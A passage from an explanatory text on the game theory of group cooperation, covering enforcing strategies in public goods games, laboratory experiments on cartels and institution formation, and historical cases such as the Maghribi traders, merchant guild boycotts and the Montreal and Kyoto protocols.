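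A single player can withhold only one unit. At r = 4 in a group of ten, an opponent who always keeps while the other eight contribute gets 1 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.2, more than the 4 from full cooperation. At r = 6, the same opponent gets 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.8, less than the 6 from full cooperation. A subgroup can withhold more. At r = 4, two insiders who use the grim trigger are enough, because a lone keeper then gets at most 3.8.

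Li and Hao also proved that their strategies resist collusion, meaning that no group of opponents can raise its average payoff by withholding contributions together. Their proof relies on r/n being more than 1/2, because any two players who both withhold their contributions then lose more than they save. This holds even if nobody punishes them, so the enforcing strategy plays no part in this step.

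A cap also does not guarantee that cooperation is the best reply. An outsider reaches the full-cooperation payoff only if everyone else contributes. If one other outsider always keeps, the insiders using the grim trigger stop contributing for good, and the remaining outsiders do best to keep as well. It is therefore still an equilibrium for everyone to keep, although Li and Hao describe cooperation as individually optimal for any single opponent.

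### Outsiders who have to learn

Outsiders may not know what rule they face. Li and Hao tested this with software players that learn by trial and error, in a three-player game with r = 2. One learner facing two players with an enforcing rule soon learned to contribute. When one enforcing player faced two independent learners, cooperation collapsed because each learner kept changing the conditions the other was learning under. When the enforcing player announced its rule in advance and the two learners acted as one alliance, they learned to contribute. Joint action usually threatens an agreement, but it helped here because the pair had only a fixed rule to respond to.

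Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, found a similar pattern among firms that choose how much to produce. One firm follows a rule that equates its long-run profit with the average profit of its rivals. It usually produces its share of the output under perfect competition, but occasionally produces enough to drive the price to zero. A single learning rival settled on the low output that the two would choose as a cartel. When there were two learning rivals, they did not settle on the cartel output, and their profits averaged about 0.040 each, less than the 0.050 they would have earned if both had restricted their output.

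The success with one rival is weaker evidence of control than it looks. The learner chose between two outputs, 1/4 and 1/3, by comparing only their profits in the current round. Against the rule's usual output, 1/4 earned 0.063 and 1/3 earned 0.056. When the rule flooded the market, 1/4 lost less, so the learner never had to give up current profit to choose it. Both firms also ended up with 0.054, about half the 0.111 that each earns in the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

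Ueda and colleagues proved that any group of firms short of the whole industry can enforce the same equality between its members' average profit and the average profit of the rest, if the members coordinate their total output. They expect that an alliance of all firms but one could lead the last firm to collude, but they simulated only a single firm following the rule. The prediction is plausible, since the last firm's best reply to the alliance's usual output is its cartel share. But the alliance produces at the competitive level. With three firms, total output in a normal round would be 0.83, compared with 0.75 in the Nash equilibrium, so customers would pay a lower price.

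People do not always find the best reply either. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment on the prisoners' dilemma in which people cooperated twice as often with generous strategies as with extortionate ones, though full cooperation would have earned them the most against both. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. Once they had learned, they cooperated about equally with both.

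### Mistakes

Players who copy the others' behaviour also copy their mistakes. Suppose all ten players use proportional tit-for-tat, and each has a 1% chance in any round of failing to contribute when they mean to. The average contribution then falls by 1% a round. After 100 rounds it is 37% of its starting level, and it eventually reaches zero.

A generous strategy limits the damage from lapses but weakens the incentive to contribute. If all ten players use one with a slope of 0.9 and a baseline of 4, the same lapses leave contributions at about 97%. However, a player who never contributes then averages 3.91 against nine generous players, only 0.09 per round less than by contributing. At a slope of 0.8, that player averages 4.42 and does better than by contributing.

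Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, showed that in general a permanent defector outperforms a population of generous players if the group size n is more than (2 − s)/(1 − s), where s is the slope of the generous strategy. For a slope of 0.8, this limit is 6. In their simulations of populations whose members imitate successful strategies, generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer than six, while selfish ones took over in larger groups. They concluded that large groups need something more than repetition, such as alliances or institutions.

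Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed a "friendly rival" strategy. A friendly rival restores full cooperation with players using the same strategy when mistakes are rare, but never lets any co-player earn more than it does in the long run. Their version has five rules: contribute if everyone did, accept punishment for your own lapses, punish those who have defected more often than you, take opportunities to restore cooperation, and otherwise defect.

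After a single lapse, the first three rules work like Barrett's Getting-Even. The strategy is an equilibrium. A player who abandons it cannot out-earn any other player, and the group's total cannot exceed the total from full cooperation, so the deviator cannot earn more than each player earns under full cooperation.

The strategy must remember the last 2n − 1 rounds, or 19 rounds for ten players, so that it can correct up to n − 1 mistakes. Any friendly rival must remember at least n rounds. The strategy protects its user from exploitation, but it does not get determined outsiders to cooperate. Against players who always keep, it also keeps.

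### Impatience

An enforced relation between payoffs holds only on average over many rounds, and never exactly if players discount the future. Suppose a player using proportional tit-for-tat contributes in the first round and the other nine never contribute. The player falls behind the others by 1 in that round and never makes it up. The gap in average payoff is zero over an endless game without discounting, but 1 − δ with discounting, or 0.1 at δ = 0.9.

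Ueda (2026) proved the strongest guarantee for patient players in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*. The total expected departure from the enforced relation stays within a fixed bound, however long the game lasts and whatever the other players do. Earlier results for endless games without discounting assumed that each player's behaviour settles to a long-run average, which an opponent can prevent by alternating between ever longer spells of cooperation and defection. Hilbe and colleagues had found such a bound for social dilemmas of fixed length, and Ueda's covers any repeated game with a finite number of actions.

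Govaert (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, extended the theory to groups whose members share a discount factor δ. For two players, Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, determined exactly which relations a player can enforce at a given δ. Tit-for-tat can guarantee equal payoffs in the prisoners' dilemma only if the players do not discount at all. A longer memory does not let a player enforce more relations, because if any strategy can enforce a relation, so can one that uses only the opponent's last action and the probabilities with which the player chose its own last action.

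## Experiments and historical cases

According to the patience test, collusion should get only a little harder as the number of sellers in a market grows. In the earlier example, where the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, suppose n firms share the monopoly output of 6 equally and return to the stage-game Nash equilibrium if anyone produces more. They need a δ of at least (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n), which is 0.53 for two firms, 0.57 for three, 0.61 for four and 0.64 for five. In laboratory experiments, however, the number of sellers has a much larger effect.

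### Two sellers and four

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. Subjects played the firms and chose how much to produce in each round. Two-firm markets showed some collusion, and three-firm markets tended to produce the Nash output. Markets with four or five firms never colluded and typically produced the Nash output or more, so prices were often lower than theory predicts even for firms that don't cooperate.

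*Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other experiments with similar results, starting with Fouraker and Siegel's in 1963, which found slightly more collusion between two firms than among three. In a 2018 experiment by Fonseca and colleagues, firms that could not communicate chose more collusive output as their number fell from six to four and again from four to two, so collusion can keep declining as the number of firms rises above four.

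Subjects in short experiments may not have enough time to learn to collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested this by replicating a 1,200-period experiment. In the original, markets were very competitive for the first 25 to 50 periods and then slowly became more collusive. The replication had the same result in two-firm markets, but none of its four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and average output stayed above the Nash level.

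The patience needed to sustain low output is only slightly higher with four firms (0.61) than with two (0.53), which can hardly explain why four firms cooperate less. Doubt about the other firms is a more likely explanation. If a firm gives each rival an independent 70% chance of sticking to low output, the chance that all three rivals do so in a four-firm market is only 34%. With two firms, each also knows at once who broke an agreement, and a firm that raises its output punishes only the culprit. With four firms, it also punishes two innocent rivals, who may mistake the punishment for a new breach.

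A subgroup also had little to gain by colluding in these markets. In the example above, the four firms earn 5.76 each in the Nash equilibrium. If three of them agree to produce 2 units each, the fourth's best reply is 3 units, and the price is 3. The three then earn 6 each, a gain of 4%, while the outsider earns 9. The outsider would also earn 9 in a cartel of all four, so it gains nothing by joining. The failure of four-firm markets to collude is therefore mainly evidence about agreements among all four firms.

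### Cartels that leave some firms out

Few experiments have let only some of the firms in a market form a cartel. Bruttel, Rau and Werner (2025), in *Partial Cartels and Ringleaders*, compared such markets with the usual design, in which a cartel must include every firm. When a cartel could leave firms out, individual subjects were less willing to talk to their competitors, because they could hope to profit from a cartel without joining it. Even so, communication was more frequent overall.

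Cartels can form more often when partial cartels are allowed, even if each firm is less willing to talk, because an all-inclusive cartel needs everyone's consent. If each of four firms is willing to talk with probability 0.8, all four are willing only 41% of the time. If the chance of free riding lowers that probability to 0.6, at least two are willing 82% of the time.

Prices were higher when enough firms joined a cartel, but Bruttel and colleagues concluded that only cartels that included every firm could achieve high prices. Subgroups formed but gained much less than a full cartel would have. A second experiment tested policies that treat a cartel's ringleader differently from other members. These policies could backfire by making cartels easier to form, because a firm that took the lead set an example for the others.

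### Groups that vote on their own policing

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested directly whether people accept a group that lets others benefit from it. In their game, which closely resembles the contribution game, each of four players gets 20 points and can put any number of them into a common fund. Each point contributed gives every player 0.4 points in one version and 0.65 in the other.

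Before contributing, the players can form an organisation. Each says whether they want to join, and those who do then learn how many want to join and vote on whether to form it. If the vote is unanimous, the organisation exists for that round, its members share a cost of 2 points, and the computer contributes each member's full 20 points. Non-members don't have to contribute. If anyone votes no, all four players choose their own contributions.

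The minimum viable size is three with a return of 0.4 and two with a return of 0.65. The table shows how often participants voted to form an organisation, and the payoffs if outsiders keep all their points. A player gets 20 if nobody contributes.

| Participants | Return | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Share of votes that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 36 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
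| 4 | 0.4 | 31.5 | no outsiders | 69% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 25.0 | 46 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.65 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 51.5 | no outsiders | 91% |

If players care only about their own points, they should accept any viable organisation, and exactly the minimum number should join, as in Barrett's treaty model. In each version of the experiment, 44 subjects played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. They usually voted down viable organisations that left somebody out, and most of the organisations they formed included all four players. With a return of 0.4, 79 of the 95 organisations had all four players and only 15 had three. With a return of 0.65, 90 of 132 had all four. The minimum viable size did work as a lower limit, since very few organisations were smaller.

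Kosfeld and colleagues asked subjects who had volunteered how many players they expected to take part. On average, these subjects gave a probability above 60% to all four and, with a return of 0.4, only 22% to exactly three. Subjects therefore did not end up with four members by accident while aiming for three.

Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a dislike of inequality. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, which they use, players lose α points of satisfaction for every point by which others are ahead of them, averaged over the other players. With a return of 0.4, a member of a three-player organisation prefers to vote no if α is above 0.48. With a return of 0.65, their formula gives a threshold of 2.66 (they print 2.23, which is the value for a return of 0.6). Rejection forfeits more earnings in that version, and subjects rejected three-player organisations less often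 there. Most proposals can fail even if few people feel strongly about inequality. If 28% of members vote no, independently of one another, 63% of proposals among three people fail.

Self-interest may also explain many of the rejections. With a return of 0.4, players contributed an average of 4.2 points in rounds without an organisation and earned about 22.5, only 0.8 less than members of a three-player organisation would get if the outsider contributed nothing. With a return of 0.65, they earned about 33.6 in such rounds, well above the 25 that members of a two-player organisation could count on. Rejection could also benefit players later, because the same four people met again in the next round. If a refusal persuaded the fourth player to join, each of the other three gained about 8 points per round. The experiment cannot separate self-interest from fairness as a motive.

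Whatever their motive, the subjects carried out their threat not to go ahead without the others, which Barrett's theory treats as empty. In most cases, three players refused to go ahead on their own. Over the 20 rounds, organisations of four became more common, while the number of smaller ones did not change.

With a return of 0.4, the option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points. With a return of 0.65, they rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Players in the 0.65 version who failed to agree contributed only 8.5, less than players who never had the option, although the evidence for this effect is weaker.

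The experiment tests whether people will join a group but not whether they would keep it together by punishing one another, because the computer enforced the agreement at no risk to the members. Kosfeld and colleagues ran an extra version with 52 subjects in which members could cheat but faced a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Subjects learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. Players who relied on trigger strategies would face the same problem of getting others to join.

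### One round with four players or forty

Players in a one-shot game cannot punish each other, so any effect of group size must come from something other than threats. Barcelo and Capraro recruited subjects online for such games and found that group size had opposite effects in two of them.

In their public goods game, each player had 10 cents, and each cent contributed paid half a cent to every player in the group. The 66 subjects assigned to groups of 40 contributed significantly more than the 62 assigned to groups of four. In the other game, described earlier, a cooperator pays 10 cents to create 30 cents for the others. The 78 subjects assigned to groups of 11 cooperated less in this game than the 75 assigned to pairs, but the evidence is weaker, since chance alone would produce such a difference about 4% of the time.

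The minimum viable size changes in the same direction as these results. In the public goods game, it is three of the four people in the small group and three of the 40 in the large one. Full cooperation would also earn each player 20 cents in the small group and $2 in the large one. In the other game, full cooperation earns each player 20 cents at either group size, but the minimum viable size rises from two to five.

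Barcelo and Capraro compared the results with two standard models of unselfish behaviour. The inequality model that Kosfeld and colleagues used predicts the fall in the second game but no change in the first. A simple model in which people care about the group's total payoff predicts the rise in the first game but no change in the second. So dislike of inequality may explain the votes against small organisations, but it is not enough to explain how group size affects cooperation in general.

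Each game was played at only two group sizes, so the results do not show where between them behaviour changes. Barcelo and Capraro cite some evidence from repeated games. One experiment varied group size from two to five while keeping the cost and total benefit of cooperating constant. Pairs cooperated more than groups of three, but groups of three, four and five did not differ significantly. They also cite an analysis of 27 public goods experiments, mostly with repeated play, which found that group size had a moderate positive effect on cooperation.

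### The Maghribi traders

Historical cases can involve much larger stakes and much longer relationships than any experiment. The best-known case of collective punishment among merchants is that of the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants from Muslim Sicily, Spain and North Africa west of Egypt. A merchant in Fustat, or Old Cairo, could avoid a long journey by having an agent sell goods in Palermo. But the agent could report a lower price than the buyer had paid and keep the difference.

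The economic historian Avner Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that the Maghribi traders kept agents from cheating by acting as a coalition. Merchants hired agents from within the group, and no member would hire an agent who had cheated another member. His analysis combined historical records with a simple game-theoretical model.

Greif argues that even a merchant who had lost nothing would refuse to hire a cheat, because a cheat has less to lose and so costs more to keep honest. Suppose an agent can steal 100 once, δ is 0.9, and each year there is a 30% chance that an agent's job ends for unrelated reasons. An honest agent whose job ends finds another at once, but nobody hires a known cheat.

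An honest agent who earns w per year can expect to keep earning it indefinitely, which is worth w/(1 − 0.9) = 10w. A wage of 10 brings this to 100, which is enough to keep the agent honest. If a merchant defies the others and hires a known cheat, the cheat's income will last only as long as that job. It is worth w/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 2.7w, so the merchant must pay 37 to keep the cheat honest. Merchants therefore save 27 a year by hiring agents with clean records.

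Refusing to hire a cheat costs the merchants nothing, so they have no reason to stop, whereas the ten contributors must all give up their cooperation to punish someone. But the punishment depends on what merchants expect of one another. If they all expect others to hire the cheat again, he has as much to lose as any other agent, and nobody has a reason to refuse him. If cheats could always find another job at once, merchants would have to pay the full 100 every year to keep any agent honest. Greif argued that twelfth-century Genoese merchants came closer to expecting cheats to be rehired, and relied more on courts.

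Almost all the evidence on the Maghribi traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a synagogue in Fustat where people left discarded writings that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents connected with the traders, mostly letters. In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) defended his reading of five episodes. In one, other traders accused Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem of embezzling a Maghribi's money. Abūn wrote that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters, and later that nobody would go into partnership with him. In another, a merchant in Egypt accused Yaḥyā ben Mūsā in Tunisia of keeping the proceeds of a sale, and Yaḥyā complained that people who owed him money had conspired not to pay.

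Those debtors profited from the punishment, as the victim does in Farrell and Maskin's version of the prisoners' dilemma. Greif had included this in his account of the coalition, in which traders did not hold it against someone who cheated a known cheater.

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, stating that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They pointed out that the traders could go to Jewish courts, Muslim judges and the sultan's officials, and that the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to collect a debt. Many traders also had formal partnerships, which legally defined their investments, profit shares and dates for settling accounts.

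Much of the dispute is over the meaning of single words. Edwards and Ogilvie argued that Abūn's accusers had gone to court, so the damage to his reputation only added to legal sanctions. Greif replied that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which can mean any gathering place. He also counted the lawsuits between merchants and agents in the scholarship that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, and found four in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts.

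The two sides are now closer than they were in 2008. Greif accepts that the traders used courts for debts, settlements and registering agreements, and says the question is how much courts did to keep distant agents honest. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that a subset of the traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped to enforce contracts informally. According to Greif's *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Edwards and Ogilvie first called the legal system the main mechanism, but by 2012 thought the evidence too thin to judge its relative importance.

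Five episodes and four lawsuits are little evidence for estimating how often each method worked. Abūn's and Yaḥyā's letters show that merchants with no part in a quarrel withdrew business or money from the accused. They cannot show how many agents stayed honest for fear of the same treatment, because the letters would look the same whether an agent was deterred or never tempted. Greif tried to address this problem by comparing other predictions of his model with the records, as he did for Genoa.

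### Boycotts by merchant guilds

Merchants also risked mistreatment by the rulers of the towns they visited. Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds helped protect their members from such rulers, because a guild could organise a boycott of a town that mistreated them. A boycott by only some merchants may not be enough to deter a ruler.

Suppose ten merchants visit a town every year. The ruler earns 19 from the first merchant's trade, 17 from the second, and so on down to 1 from the tenth, or 100 in total. Seizing a merchant's goods brings the ruler 10. If only the victim stays away afterwards, the ruler loses just 1 a year and will refrain only if δ is at least 10/11. Now suppose that a group of k merchants stays away whenever the ruler robs anybody. The ruler's best crime is to rob the whole group at once, for a gain of 10k and a loss of k² in each later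 year, so the group is safe if

δ ≥ 10/(10 + k).

The threshold for the ruler's δ is 0.5 if all ten merchants boycott and 0.67 if five do. If δ is 0.6, a boycott protects the merchants when all ten join but not when only five do.

A complete boycott is also hard to maintain. When all ten merchants stay away, the first to return brings the ruler 19 a year, which the ruler will not risk for a single theft of 10 unless δ is below 10/29, or about 0.34. That merchant can therefore trust the ruler and will probably get excellent terms. The ruler's promise is most believable during the boycott, which is also when each merchant has the most to gain by returning. So the merchants must also be able to punish one another, which Greif, Milgrom and Weingast saw as a reason for a formal guild with power over its members.

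North German trading towns used this power when they stopped supplying Norway in 1284. When Bremen refused to take part, the other towns excluded it from their association. The exclusion shows that the threat against members was real, but not that protection was the guilds' main purpose, because a guild that can keep its members out of a town can also make them hold back goods to raise prices. In a 1995 comment on the argument, Ogilvie questioned whether merchant guilds were beneficial at all.

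### Montreal and Kyoto

No authority can force sovereign states to join an agreement, yet almost every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1998, Barrett contrasted it with the newly negotiated Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The Montreal Protocol deters countries from staying out by restricting their trade with members, while Kyoto has no deterrent.

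Suppose members in the contribution game refuse to trade with outsiders, and each broken link lowers both sides' payoffs by 0.1 per round. A player who joins k existing members contributes a unit and gives up trade with the remaining outsiders, but regains trade with the members.

| Existing members (k) | Payoff from staying out | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
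| 8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

With the trade restriction, joining is better than staying out once the agreement has eight members, and it then grows to include all ten. Below eight, the restriction attracts nobody, and a group of three is worse off with it than with no agreement. The threat to refuse trade is also easier to believe than a threat to stop contributing, because nine members facing a single outsider lose 0.1 each by refusing to trade but would lose 2.6 each by ending their cooperation.

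In Barrett's theory, broad cooperation depends on sanctions and on the underlying costs and benefits, which negotiators cannot change. Montreal and Kyoto differed in both, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in participation was due to the trade restrictions.

Kosfeld and colleagues noted that some other governments became less willing to continue with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States withdrew in 2001. Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, said he did not think the protocol would succeed without the United States. In 2006, a scientific council advised the Dutch government not to follow the Kyoto criteria too strictly, partly because large countries had not ratified them. These reactions resemble the votes against three-player organisations in the laboratory. They also fit a purely selfish calculation, since the loss of a large member can leave the others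 below the minimum viable size.

The rarity of sanctions in treaties is just as hard to interpret. Barrett recounts that Chayes and Chayes argued that states comply because of a norm of keeping agreements, since treaties seldom authorise sanctions and members seldom use them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply because they avoid agreements demanding enough to need enforcement. Sanctions also go unused when the threat of them deters everybody. Almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which left hardly any non-members to restrict trade with, but the same would have happened if every country had wanted to phase out the chemicals anyway.
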